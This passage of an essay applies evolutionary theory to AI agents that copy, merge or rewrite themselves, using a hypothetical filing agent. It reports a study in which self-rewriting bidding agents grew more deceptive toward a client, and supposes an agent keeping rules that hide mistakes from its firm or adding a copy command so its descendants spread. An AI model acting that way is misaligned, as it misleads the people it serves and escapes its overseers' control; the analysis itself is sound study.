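*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) comes close in another respect, because its models pass on the results of training. It trained eight adapters on one frozen model with 7 billion weights. Four adapters wrote programming problems and four solved them. All eight trained continuously for 200 updates. Every ten updates, the system replaced the lowest-ranked adapter in each group with a child of one or two high-ranked parents. Making the child took seconds, because the system only altered one parent's weights or combined those of two.

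In this system, copying creates the generations, so an adapter that survived from start to finish went through 200 updates and no generations. An adapter from a line that the system replaced as often as possible could be about 20 generations from its founder. The children started near their parents' level and regained it within 10 to 20 updates, so they clearly inherited what their parents had learned. But Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that new behaviour comes from the training after copying, not from the alterations made during it, which means that most of the useful variation arises between copies.

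(When a child takes over a removed adapter's place, it might be saved under the old file name. This could look like an in-place change, but the child descends from the adapters that supplied its numbers.)

The population averaged 38.2 on mathematics benchmarks, against 34.1 for a single adapter with the same amount of training. This is weak evidence that selection helps, because a version with one problem-writer and one solver, and so no population, already beat the single adapter on most benchmarks. The researchers attribute most of the gain to separating the two roles.

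### Family trees of published models

Hugging Face, a website where people publish models, provides the largest record of descent by training. Developers who upload a model there can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on the site and treats each recorded fine-tuning as a link between parent and child. One tree begins with a model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. Of the IBM model's 18 children, five are fine-tuned and 13 are compressed versions. Only two, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some other trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

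Laufer and colleagues then found that models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would normally produce the opposite, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates parent and child. Siblings are probably closer because their changes tend to go in the same direction. If a parent supports ten languages and each developer who fine-tunes it keeps only English, the children will match one another and not the parent. This shift belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, since it would happen even if every model left the same number of offspring.

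The study compared the models' labels and descriptions, such as licence, language and task, but not their weights. A child's licence differed from its parent's in about 15 per cent of cases, but a developer can change a licence without changing how the model works. Some of the likeness between siblings may come from shared publishing software, since the descriptions of about 30 per cent of derived models mention automatic generation. The study is therefore better evidence about what developers do with models than about what models inherit.

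The trees also count publications, not training runs. A developer might fine-tune a model, use the result for a month, fine-tune a copy of that, and upload only the last version with the original as its parent. The tree would then show one generation instead of two. The trees also omit any descent that nobody recorded, and they omit a teacher model whose output served as training data unless the developer named it.

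### Models with two parents

People can also make a model by combining the weights of two others. The simplest way is to average them, number by number. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, describe a system called GENOME that does this with adapters and gives the better parent more influence. If parents 1 and 2 have test scores f₁ and f₂, each number in the child is

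**w = t w₁ + (1 − t) w₂, where t = f₁/(f₁ + f₂)**

If the parents score 60 and 40, t is 0.6. At a position where the parents have values of 0.5 and 0.1, the child then has 0.34. The child is a new model that can run and be merged again, so it is an offspring of both parents, one generation from each.

Averaging reduces variation. In a large population, if the system pairs parents at random and averages them equally, the variance of each number halves every generation, and less than a thousandth is left after ten generations. Critics of Darwin raised the same problem in the 1860s, when many people thought offspring blended their parents' traits. Genes avoid it because they are inherited whole. One of PopuLoRA's methods of combining adapters is closer to genetic inheritance, since it takes each layer's numbers intact from one parent or the other. GENOME instead replaces some of the lost variation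 by adding small random changes.

An extended version, GENOME+, adds a step called "succession", described as the transfer of experience from parent to offspring. But the step moves a model's weights towards those of the best performers in the population and away from those of the worst, whether or not they are its parents. This is a sideways transfer, so it adds no generation.

Merging normally requires related parents. GENOME's first parents were ten specialists that the researchers had fine-tuned from a single small model, so the same position in each file had a similar role. *EvoMerge* (Jiang, 2024), an earlier proposal to evolve models by merging, left merging models with different origins to future research. Subliminal learning is also much stronger between closely related models. Common ancestry matters for both kinds of inheritance, somewhat as belonging to the same species matters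 for animal mating.

The two projects treat the parents differently after a merge. *EvoMerge* proposes deleting the old generation, so every model in the population at a given time would be the same number of rounds from the start. GENOME keeps its best models alongside their children, so a model in the tenth round may be anywhere from zero to ten generations from the founders.

A merged model may also have no single generation number. If one parent is two steps from the original model and the other is six, their child is three steps away through the first parent and seven through the second. Both figures are correct, so a record needs to keep both parents, not just a number. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their comparison of relatives because a family with merges is not a tree. They found that merges were still much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. However, they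 suggested that if merging becomes popular, nearly all models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected family.

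## Can an agent that rewrites itself without copying have generations?

An agent that rewrites itself without copying does not go through generations, however much it changes. Clerk could rewrite its own prompt, memory and scaffold a hundred times in a year and, by December, share little with the January version except its weights. None of those rewrites would count as a generation, because none would create a second agent.

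Natural selection could not have acted on Clerk either, because all of Lewontin's conditions fail:

- **Variation.** There is only one individual. Version 40 differs from version 41, but the two never exist at the same time.
- **Differences in fitness.** Clerk is the whole population, so its fitness is always the average.
- **Inheritance.** Version 41 resembles version 40 because it consists mostly of the same files, much as a woman of 41 resembles herself at 40. Neither is the other's parent.

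The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. If we count a surviving agent as its own single offspring, the covariance between fitness and any trait is zero, because the population has only one member. So if Clerk's memory grows from 4 rules to 104, the whole gain falls under the equation's transmission term.

A looser kind of filtering is still possible. *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. There is only one Earth, so any explanation of its stability by selection has to work without a population. One proposal is sequential selection, in which a single system passes through unstable states that soon break down, until it settles in one that lasts. Similarly, if Clerk rewrites any rule that brings complaints, most of its rules will bring few complaints after a hundred rewrites.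 These rules needn't be good, since a rule that hides mistakes from the firm would last as well as one that prevents them.

### Selection by survival alone

Selection can do more when the firm runs a hundred Clerks and deletes those that file badly, even if it never copies the rest. Bourrat (2014), in *From survivors to replicators*, takes an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains last and end up on beaches. The average toughness of the remaining grains rises, although no grain reproduces.

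Bourrat calls such things "survivors" and simulates 5,000 of them. Each has a fixed chance of surviving each step, which the program picks at random between 0 and 0.99. If every value in that range is equally likely, the expected results are:

| Steps | Survivors left | Their average chance of surviving the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2,475 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 411 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.98 |

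No individual changes, so the whole rise in the average is selection. The population is also dying out.

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard treats persistence as the basic measure of evolutionary success, and reproduction as only one of several ways to succeed. He argues in *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction* that ecosystems fit models built on persistence but don't fully fit models built on reproduction. Papale (2021), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, quotes Bouchard's main example, the quaking aspen. A grove can live for thousands of years and take ground from other species while remaining what Bouchard counts as a single tree.

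Papale replies that the trunks in a grove vary, and that the fitter ones can produce more trunks. The grove would then change through the reproduction of its trunks. That seems right about aspens. A hundred uncopied Clerks are a clearer example of change without reproduction, because no part of them reproduces.

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has been developing similar ideas since 2014 to make the Gaia hypothesis respectable among Darwinists. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, he considers extending Lewontin's conditions so that lasting longer counts alongside leaving more offspring.

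Agents differ from quartz in one important way, which is that they can lose the trait that saved them. Say that 50 of the 100 Clerks have the rule about large bills, and the firm deletes the other 50. The share with the rule goes from 50 to 100 per cent. If every remaining Clerk then rewrites its memory overnight, with an even chance of dropping the rule, the share falls back to about 50 per cent. Selection contributed +50 points and transmission −50. Selection by survival therefore needs something like inheritance within each agent, so that today's version resembles yesterday's. Papale's general condition is that successive states of the population must be correlated. (He calls this "memory", which has nothing to do with an agent's memory files.)

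Survival alone can change a population, and people who hold the standard view generally accept this, as Zhang and Li (2025) point out in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*. As Bourrat says, whether to call the result evolution is mostly a matter of words. If the firm culls a hundred Clerks but never copies them, they undergo selection but have no generations. The disagreement is over whether such a population could build anything complicated.

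### Why the number of carriers matters

Deleting the worst agents can explain why most of those left have a useful rule, but it explains much less well how an agent acquires a long series of improvements, each building on the last. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection helps explain such a series by making successful variants common, which creates more places where the next improvement can arise.

Take a Clerk that has made one improvement, and assume that any Clerk with that improvement has a 1 per cent chance each week of making a second. With a single carrier, the chance of a second improvement this week is 1 per cent. With a hundred copies, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

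**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63**

or about 63 per cent. (This assumes that the copies' chances are independent. A hundred identical agents with identical invoices might all miss the same thing.)

Deletion gives no such advantage. If the firm deletes the 99 Clerks that lack the first improvement, the share of Clerks that have it rises from 1 to 100 per cent, but still only one Clerk has it.

The difference grows with each further improvement. Two hypothetical firms each have a hundred Clerks. Whenever a Clerk at the first firm makes an improvement, the firm replaces the other 99 with copies of that Clerk. Each improvement takes about 1.6 weeks on average, so ten take about 16 weeks. The second firm never copies. After 100 weeks, its average Clerk has made one improvement, and the chance that any of the hundred has made ten is about 1 in 130,000.

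Bourrat accepts the point. He says that complex adaptations could in principle appear among survivors, given enough luck or an enormous population, but that a run of lucky mutations is close to impossible. His later simulations add the missing pieces one at a time, starting with a single individual that can reproduce:

| What offspring inherit | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the ability to reproduce | The population dies out after about 700 steps |
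| At most a fifth inherit the ability to reproduce, but survival chances are random | The population recovers, but the hardiest type levels off at about 5 per cent |
| As above, but offspring also inherit their parent's survival chance | The hardiest type takes over |

The middle row is the most useful for thinking about agents. Reproduction by itself maintains the population, but the offspring of hardy parents are no hardier than other offspring, so earlier successes don't accumulate.

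Bourrat also lets the ability to reproduce mutate. Individuals that pass it on more reliably leave more descendants, and after about 100,000 steps nearly every individual can reproduce. He concludes that selection by survival can produce reproduction and doesn't need it to exist first. The same could happen to agents that edit their own scaffolds. If one of a hundred uncopied Clerks adds a working copy command that its copies inherit, its descendants will soon outnumber the others unless something stops them.

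### New agents without parents

A population can also gain new members that have no parents. Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, divides reproduction into multiplication, which supplies new individuals, and inheritance, which makes them resemble earlier ones. He argues that evolution needs only the effects of these two processes on the population, and that other processes can have the same effects.

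Zhang and Li describe his thought experiment, in which a researcher synthesises bacteria that can't reproduce and exposes them to a poison. She counts the survivors of each type, enters the numbers in a spreadsheet, and synthesises a new batch in the same proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant type dominates, although no bacterium is the parent of any other. A firm could easily do the same with agents. If 80 per cent of the Clerks that survive a month have the rule about large bills, the firm could install a new batch of Clerks and give the rule to 80 per cent of them.

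Zhang and Li deny that the bacteria evolve, partly because the researcher does all the work. They compare the bacteria to a woman who seems to swim well because other people are moving her limbs underwater. That argument is too broad, because it would also rule out evolution in nearly all agents, which depend on outside machinery for copying. Their other reason, that nothing links one batch to the next by descent, is stronger. In the firm's case, the rule has a line of descent because someone copies its text into each batch, but no Clerk descends from any particular earlier Clerk. Numbering the batches therefore counts rounds, not steps from parent to offspring.

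Papale builds on Charbonneau's argument. He argues that selection can occur in a population only if there are differences in fitness and the population's successive states are correlated. To produce complex adaptations, the population must also replace its lost members, by whatever means. His example is an animal and its microbes. In one mathematical model, each young host draws its microbes at random from a pool that all earlier hosts contributed to, so the combination of host and microbes has too many sources to have a parent.

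Zhang and Li answer that a host and microbes that meet in this way don't share a fate. A mutation that kills the host may do the microbes little harm, because they can live elsewhere. Agents that a firm assembles from a shared library of tools and prompts have the same weakness as units of selection. Deleting one Clerk doesn't affect a tool that fifty others use, so selection may act more effectively on the tools than on the Clerks.

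Neither proposal gives generations to an agent that only rewrites itself, because in both of them something has to make new agents.

### When the improvements are deliberate

The two firms' Clerks improved by luck, and each had a 1 per cent chance of improving in any week. An agent that studies its own mistakes should do better. With a 60 per cent weekly chance, one Clerk would take an average of 1.7 weeks to make the next improvement, and at least one of a hundred copies would almost certainly make it in the first week. The higher chance reduces the advantage of having a hundred copies from about 63-fold to less than twofold.

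Deliberate improvement therefore weakens Godfrey-Smith's objection, at least as a reason to think that agents that are never copied can't develop complex abilities. But it doesn't make selection responsible for those abilities. The better an agent is at choosing its own edits, the more of the change belongs in the transmission term.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, show how quickly such changes can happen. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each bidder had a profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines, which the client could not see. One instance of the language model GPT-4o played the client, and another compared the bids with the profiles to find false claims. After a session, the agent reflected on what both bidders had done and rewrote its own instructions, but its weights stayed the same.

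When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the results were:

| Model | Contracts won, before and after the rewrite | Turns containing deception, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |

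Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in evolutionary theory means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. They could have tested for this by putting a few honest agents among deceptive ones and copying whichever won more contracts. But they didn't copy or delete any agents, and they limited each agent to one rewrite. The paper describes strategies adapting "over generations", but by the definition used here, the experiment had no generations. Pilgrim and colleagues likewise describe the process as happening to individuals, in contrast to the selection between agents in their own experiment.

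The experiment is decent evidence that self-rewriting under competition can make agents more deceptive, but weaker evidence that deception helps them win. The agents already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before any rewriting, so the rewrite mainly added to an existing habit. Agents that Ying and colleagues steered towards honesty could also do very well, and Gemini won every contract that way. Deceptive strategies did carry over better to new scenarios, but the sample was small. Qwen won all nine new contracts with a deceptive strategy and six (67 per cent) with an honest one.

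If a firm then deleted the agents that won the fewest contracts, selection by survival would act on the differences that the rewriting had produced.

### Overwriting and replacing

Two Clerks, on separate computers, design the same new version of themselves. One overwrites its own files and restarts. The other writes the new version to a different folder, starts it, and then deletes the old version. Afterwards each computer runs one agent, and the two agents are identical.

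Only the Clerk that replaced itself has had a generation, since only it started a second agent. Biology has similar cases, in which reproduction and growth lead to the same result. One strawberry plant may die after sending out a runner that takes root, while another only grows new leaves. The gardener finds one plant in both cases, but only the first plant has produced another.

Even a second's overlap can make a practical difference. If the new version fails to start, the Clerk that was about to replace itself can carry on as before, while the Clerk that overwrote its files is gone. With a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake in each rewrite, an agent that overwrites itself a hundred times has only a 37 per cent chance of still working at the end. (A backup would help, but something other than the broken agent would have to restore it.)

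If both versions run for an hour, the firm can compare them and keep either or both. Suppose the old version has four rules and the new one has five. Starting the new version while the old one continues raises the mean number of rules from 4 to 4.5 through transmission. If the firm then deletes the old version, selection raises the mean to 5. If it deletes the new version instead, selection returns the mean to 4. When a Clerk overwrites itself, or replaces itself without checking the result, the mean also rises from 4 to 5, but the whole change is transmission. The Clerk that replaces itself immediately has therefore had a generation in which selection could not act.

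Backups produce a case that the definition doesn't settle. The firm finds the new version of Clerk running in one folder and the old version, stopped, in another. Someone may have copied the folder and edited the copy, or saved a backup and edited the original. People can usually tell which strawberry plant sent out the runner, but identical copies of a file don't show which is the original. It seems best to count a generation here only if both versions have run as separate agents. If someone later restarts the old version, there will be two agents, and a copy event will clearly have taken place.

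### Selection inside one agent

An agent may also produce variants internally, test them and discard most of them. The immune system does something similar. When a germ enters the body, the B cells that happen to bind to it multiply. As they divide, their antibody genes mutate unusually fast, and the cells that bind more tightly tend to survive and multiply again. Within a few weeks, the body is making better antibodies. The B cells have gone through many generations within a single human generation, and the person's children don't inherit the mutations, because they aren't in the eggs or sperm.

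In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) propose building AI systems that learn through variation and selection of their own parts. They note that brains also develop partly in this way.

Clerk could do this with a rule for sorting receipts. It might write ten drafts of the rule, test them on last month's receipts and keep the best. The drafts would then have gone through selection by survival alone. If Clerk then writes ten variations on the winner, keeps the best, and repeats this process until it has done it five times, the final draft is five generations from the first winner. Clerk itself has had no generations, because only one of its rules has changed.

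The count differs if the variants are complete agents, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Clerk could run a small version of that system by duplicating its folder ten times, editing each duplicate differently and letting all ten file old invoices for a day. These ten agents are Clerk's offspring, even if they are deleted that evening. If Clerk then deletes itself and leaves the best of them running, the surviving agent is one generation from Clerk. If Clerk instead copies the best one's changes into its own files and deletes all ten, the remaining files are the same, but the surviving agent is Clerk, with an improvement taken from its offspring.

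## Which things learned in an agent's lifetime are inherited?

An agent that improves itself between copies may pass on all, some or none of the improvements. Genes hardly ever transmit what an animal has learned, so biologists can treat learning and inheritance as separate processes. For agents, whether the two are separate depends on which files the copy includes.

### The germ line and the body

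The German biologist August Weismann explained the separation in 1892. An animal has germ cells, which give rise to its eggs or sperm, and body cells, which do everything else. Germ cells produce body cells, but no change in body cells alters the hereditary material in the germ cells. Biologists call this the Weismann barrier. Practice changes a pianist's brain and hands but not her eggs, so her children have to learn the piano in their own lifetimes, even if she teaches them.

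Weismann also cut the tails off mice for five generations, and the young were still born with full tails. This is weaker evidence against Lamarckian inheritance than its fame suggests, because its proponents mostly had useful adaptations in mind, not injuries. Stronger evidence is that most animals' germ cells are set aside in the embryo, before the animal has learned anything.

Plants can pass on mutations that arise in their bodies during their lifetime. Flowers form at the tips of shoots that may have been growing for years, so a mutation in one cell at a growing tip can spread through a new branch and get into that branch's seeds. These changes are random, though, rather than learned.

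Epigenetic marks are another exception. They are chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active without changing the sequence, and an organism's surroundings can alter them. Mammals erase most of the marks soon after fertilisation and again in the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so few reach the next generation. Plants erase fewer. In the 1740s Linnaeus described a toadflax with unusually symmetrical flowers, and biologists later traced the shape to a mark that switches off one gene. The plants can pass the mark on through their seeds, but it is sometimes lost, and the usual flowers return.

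### What goes into a copy of Clerk

After six months of filing invoices, Clerk might have acquired all of the following.

| What Clerk has acquired | Does it survive a restart? | Does it enter a copy of Clerk's folder? |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | Only if the scaffold saves it | Only if the scaffold saves it |
| Memory files | Yes | Yes |
| Installed tools | Yes | Yes if they are in the folder, but not if Clerk installed them elsewhere on the computer |
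| An adapter trained on Clerk's work | Yes, once saved | Yes, but it needs the frozen weights that it was trained with |
| Updated weights | Yes, once saved | Yes |

A new Clerk has none of this if the firm starts it from a *clean image*, a snapshot of the files as they were on the day of installation. It therefore inherits the memory file only if the firm copies the folder instead.

A clean image works much like a germ line. If the working Clerks file and learn well, the firm may start more agents from the image, but nothing the Clerks learn gets into it. A working Clerk and a new one from the same image are siblings. But if an engineer adds a working Clerk's best rules to the image, every later Clerk will start with those rules.

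When a model summarises the memory file before each copy, the rules in the file are only partly inherited. If each rule has an even chance of surviving each summary, about 3 per cent of the original rules will remain after five successive copies. Like the methylation mark in toadflax, these rules can be inherited but are unstable. They are less durable than the mark, and selection has little time to act on them.

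Hintze designed his retrained models so that only the text a parent wrote out could reach its offspring. Each model ran in a sandbox with no network access, could write only to its own directory, and could not read the other models' directories.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can steer evolution even when nothing learned is inherited. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that animals that adapt by learning are more likely to survive and breed. According to *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023), he thought this made the inheritance of acquired traits redundant. The idea remained rather vague until Hinton and Nowlan simulated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

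Each simulated organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (a switch that the organism sets by learning). Only one network out of 2²⁰, or about a million, works, and getting 19 connections right is no better than getting none right. The organism learns by setting all its switches at random. It stops if it finds the working network and otherwise tries again.

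Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, gives the rest of the set-up. There are 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 learning trials in its life. At the start half of all genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. If we call the good network the one with every connection present, an organism with even one 0 can never find it. For the others, the chance depends on how many switches they have to set:

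| Genes left to learning, all others being 1 | Chance of success in one trial | Chance of success within 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 11% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | practically 100% |

Organisms that find the good network earlier are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit the genes, including each ?, but not the switch settings the parents learned, so they have to find those again. Each 1 in place of a ? doubles the chance of success per trial, so selection can now favor organisms with more 1s. The 0s were gone after about 20 generations, or some 20,000 organisms. Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's search never solved the problem.

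They claim that a learning trial can be almost as helpful to the search as a whole new organism, and the arithmetic supports this. If every gene is a 1 or a 0 at random and no organism learns, the expected number of successes among the first 1,000 organisms is about 0.001. With learning, it is about 0.56. Giving each organism a thousand trials therefore helps about as much as adding nearly 600 organisms for each one.

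The ?s never disappeared, and levelled off at about 45 per cent of genes. Hinton and Nowlan point out that there is little pressure to fix the last few connections, because a few trials are enough to set a few switches. That reasoning holds for three switches, which take eight trials on average, but 45 per cent of 20 genes is nine, and nine switches take an average of 512 trials, or half a lifetime. The ?s probably also persisted because successes were so rare at first that most of the later population descended from a handful of organisms. If all of these had a ? in the same position, there was no 1 to select there, and without mutation none could appear.

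Something similar could happen to Clerk. Suppose the firm keeps several clean images with different prompts. With some prompts, a new Clerk works out the firm's filing habits within a day. With others it takes a week, and one prompt contains a wrong instruction that feedback can't correct. The firm judges its Clerks after a month and starts more Clerks from the images that did best. No Clerk inherits a learned rule, but prompts that make the rules easy to learn become more common. If one of the prompts later includes a rule, new Clerks started from it don't need to learn that rule. Hinton and Nowlan mention a similar proposal by the biologist Conrad Waddington, in which traits that first develop in response to the environment eventually develop without that trigger.

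They also set limits on the effect. The learner must be able to recognise success, which for Clerk means that someone must tell it when a bill is in the wrong place. The effect also matters only where selection would otherwise have no gradual path. If each correct gene brought a small benefit by itself, selection could work without learning. One obstacle in the simulation was sexual reproduction, because an organism born with all 20 genes right would usually lose the combination when its genes mixed with a mate's. A firm that copies files exactly doesn't have this problem, so learning has less to add.

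Help from others can have the same effect as learning. Houghton ran a version with no ?s in which 1,024 agents worked in random groups of four, and a group succeeded if at least one member had the right gene for each of the 20 properties. The average number of right genes rose quickly to 16 but slowly after that, because a group of four agents with 16 right genes each already succeeds 97 per cent of the time. Here too, selection favoured genes that would have been useless to an agent working alone. A firm that judges its Clerks in teams might likewise spread prompts that are incomplete on their own.

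### Algorithms that pass on what they learn

Programmers who use evolutionary search can decide for themselves whether offspring inherit what their parents learned. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, define the choices in terms of candidate solutions and a "local search" that improves each one step by step. In terms of Clerk they come to this:

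| Method | What the firm judges | What the firm copies |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Filing on the first day | The files as they were on the first day |
| Baldwinian | Filing after a month of learning | The files as they were on the first day |
| Lamarckian | Filing after a month of learning | The files as they are after the month |

The Lamarckian method needs a way to write improvements back into whatever the offspring inherit. Hinton and Nowlan explain why this would be so hard for an organism. To turn a learned skill into genes, it would have to work backwards through development and learning, and find the genes that would have produced that skill. Benito and colleagues note the same difficulty in evolving robots, where the inherited code describes how to build a robot and the robot then learns with the body it has. For Clerk there is nothing to work out, because its learning consists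 of changes to the very files that the firm copies. (Hintze's retrained models are closer to the robots. A change to their weights would have to become a change to the text that trains them.)

Write-back is easy, but it isn't necessarily the best method. Turney (1996), in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, denied that Lamarckian algorithms are better than Baldwinian ones for most problems. Benito and colleagues trace the comparison to Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994), who found that Lamarckian search tends to be faster on easy problems but gets stuck more often at solutions that no small change improves. Baldwinian search is slower but more reliable on hard problems.

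Their own tests, on two puzzles about networks of linked points, partly support this. The first puzzle is to find the largest set of points with no links between them. On large random networks, the Baldwinian method found sets of 42.1 points on average, the Lamarckian 37.8 and the Darwinian 30.7. The second is to split the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The Baldwinian and Lamarckian methods practically tied on this puzzle, and the Darwinian method again came last. The first result is less relevant to agents than it looks, because the "learning" in that puzzle only removed points that broke the rules. Baldwinian search was also slower, taking 19.7 seconds per run against 3.4 on one collection of networks, because every candidate had to repeat improvements its parent had already made. Clerks that start from a clean image would have to repeat work in the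 same way.

Benito and colleagues use a puzzle with traps to show why one might want offspring to start again. A candidate is a string of n ones and zeros, divided into blocks of length k, and the goal is to fill every block with ones, from left to right. In the next block to be filled, however, having fewer ones gives a higher score until the block is complete. Step-by-step improvement therefore leads to a block of zeros and stops there.

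- A Darwinian lineage escapes only if all k zeros change at once. With n = 100 and k = 4, the chance is about one in 100 million per attempt.
- A Lamarckian lineage needs k − 1 of them to change, because learning supplies the last. That is about one in a million.
- A Baldwinian lineage has an easier way out. A string with one or two ones in the block gets the same score as its parent, since learning would take both back to the same block of zeros. Selection therefore doesn't remove it, and its descendants can gather ones by chance until learning can finish the block.

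The expected number of attempts for the whole puzzle grows as nᵏ⁺¹ for the Darwinian method, nᵏ for the Lamarckian and n² for the Baldwinian, whatever the block length. (If every learning step takes n evaluations, the Baldwinian method is faster only for blocks of four or more.) Lamarckian copying discards variation that Baldwinian copying keeps, so a firm that always copies Clerk's finished memory may get a line of Clerks that all have the same workable but second-rate habits. The firm could also mix the methods, for instance by giving half of the new Clerks the old memory, but mixtures had no consistent advantage in these tests.

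### Selection, learning and search compared

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how much faster a population adapts when its members can pass on what they learn. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions, *a* or *b*. In every generation one action succeeds, and everyone who chose it leaves offspring while the rest leave none. If *a* succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share *p* of its members choose *a*. A lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time that choice failed.

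If a share f choose a instead, the growth that the lineage loses per generation is

**R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))**

Lo and Zhao call this *growth regret*. It is zero when f = p, and close to that point it rises with the square of the gap between them. In their main example p jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, while the others still choose a with probability 0.4. There are three versions of what happens next:

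- In the Darwinian version, offspring behave exactly like their parents, so the population can adapt only by the spread of the rare lineage.
- In the Lamarckian version, the other lineage also learns. In every generation it closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap, and its offspring start from there. With λ = 0.1 its behaviour goes from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438, and so on.
- In the agent-directed version, it first makes n variants of itself. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a half in the example. An outside evaluator picks the best, which then learns as in the Lamarckian version.

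Selection between the two lineages continues in all three. The average number of generations before regret falls to 1 per cent of its starting value was:

| Version | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian, λ = 0.1 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, λ = 0.1, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, λ = 0.1, ten variants | 3.9 |

Regret is proportional to the square of the gap, so cutting regret to 1 per cent means closing about nine tenths of the gap. Learning does this in 22 generations, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. To do the same, selection has to raise the rare lineage from one in 10,000 to about nine in ten.

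The ranking isn't universal. Lo and Zhao prove it for sufficiently strict targets and for

**λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)**

where Δ is the rare lineage's initial growth advantage. Here Δ is 0.081, so λ must exceed 0.078, and the chosen value of 0.1 is only just above that. With λ = 0.01 the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than the Darwinian one. Poor learning is worse than none because it brings the majority slowly closer to the rare lineage, which then has less of an advantage and spreads more slowly.

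The Darwinian version is also handicapped because the model has no mutation. If no individual has the right behaviour at the start, selection can't produce it, and each tenfold reduction in the rare lineage's starting share adds about 28 generations. The learners, however, always move in the right direction. The model is therefore good evidence that reliable, heritable learning beats waiting for a rare type to spread, but it doesn't measure how reliable an actual agent's learning is.

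λ also combines two quantities that matter separately here, how much an individual learns and how faithfully its offspring inherit it. A Clerk that closes a fifth of the gap and passes on half of its progress has the same λ as one that closes a tenth and passes on everything. With a clean image λ is zero, however good the Clerk is at learning.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a generation is a step from parent to offspring. But when they match their terms to AI, they translate "generation" as a "model or agent improvement cycle". This translation works if each cycle produces a new agent, but not if an agent only rewrites itself, because it then goes through cycles without having offspring.

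The agent-directed version has the opposite problem, because what it counts as one generation may contain two steps of descent. Lo and Zhao match variants to offspring. If the variants are new agents, each cycle includes one step from the agent to its variants and another from the chosen variant to the next generation. With ten variants per cycle, 3.9 generations also involve about 39 trial agents, so some of the apparent speed comes from counting all of a cycle's descent as one generation. If the variants are only drafts that never run as agents, one generation per cycle is the right count.

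### Many changes in one generation

When a firm copies Clerk's whole folder, everything that Clerk has learned since it started enters the copy together, along with any rules that other agents have sent it. To see how much of the resulting change is due to selection, it helps to record a parent's files twice, when it starts and when the firm copies it. If z₀ and z₁ are the numbers of rules at those two times, and z₂ is the average number in its copies, the Price equation becomes

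**Δz̄ = E[z₁ − z₀] + Cov(w/w̄, z₁) + E[(w/w̄)(z₂ − z₁)]**

The terms measure learning, selection and changes made during copying. For example, four Clerks start with the same ten rules and learn at different rates. The firm makes more copies of the Clerks that know more, and its copying script keeps at most 40 rules.

| Agent | Rules at the start | Rules when copied | Copies | Rules in each copy |
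|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 0 | none made |
| B | 10 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| D | 10 | 45 | 2 | 40 |

Learning adds 20 rules to the mean, selection adds 7.5 and copying removes 2.5, so the mean rises from 10 to 35. Most of that rise would have happened even if the firm had copied its Clerks at random. The differences that selection acted on arose after the agents started. If the firm had used a clean image, the copying term would have been −27.5, cancelling the gains from learning and selection.

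Each copy of D is one generation from D and inherits 30 rules that D acquired. At the mutation rate that Lee, Foster and colleagues measured in *E. coli*, a line of bacteria would need about 30,000 divisions to collect 30 mutations. Rules and mutations aren't comparable in kind, but these figures illustrate why the same number of generations can involve very different amounts of inherited change.

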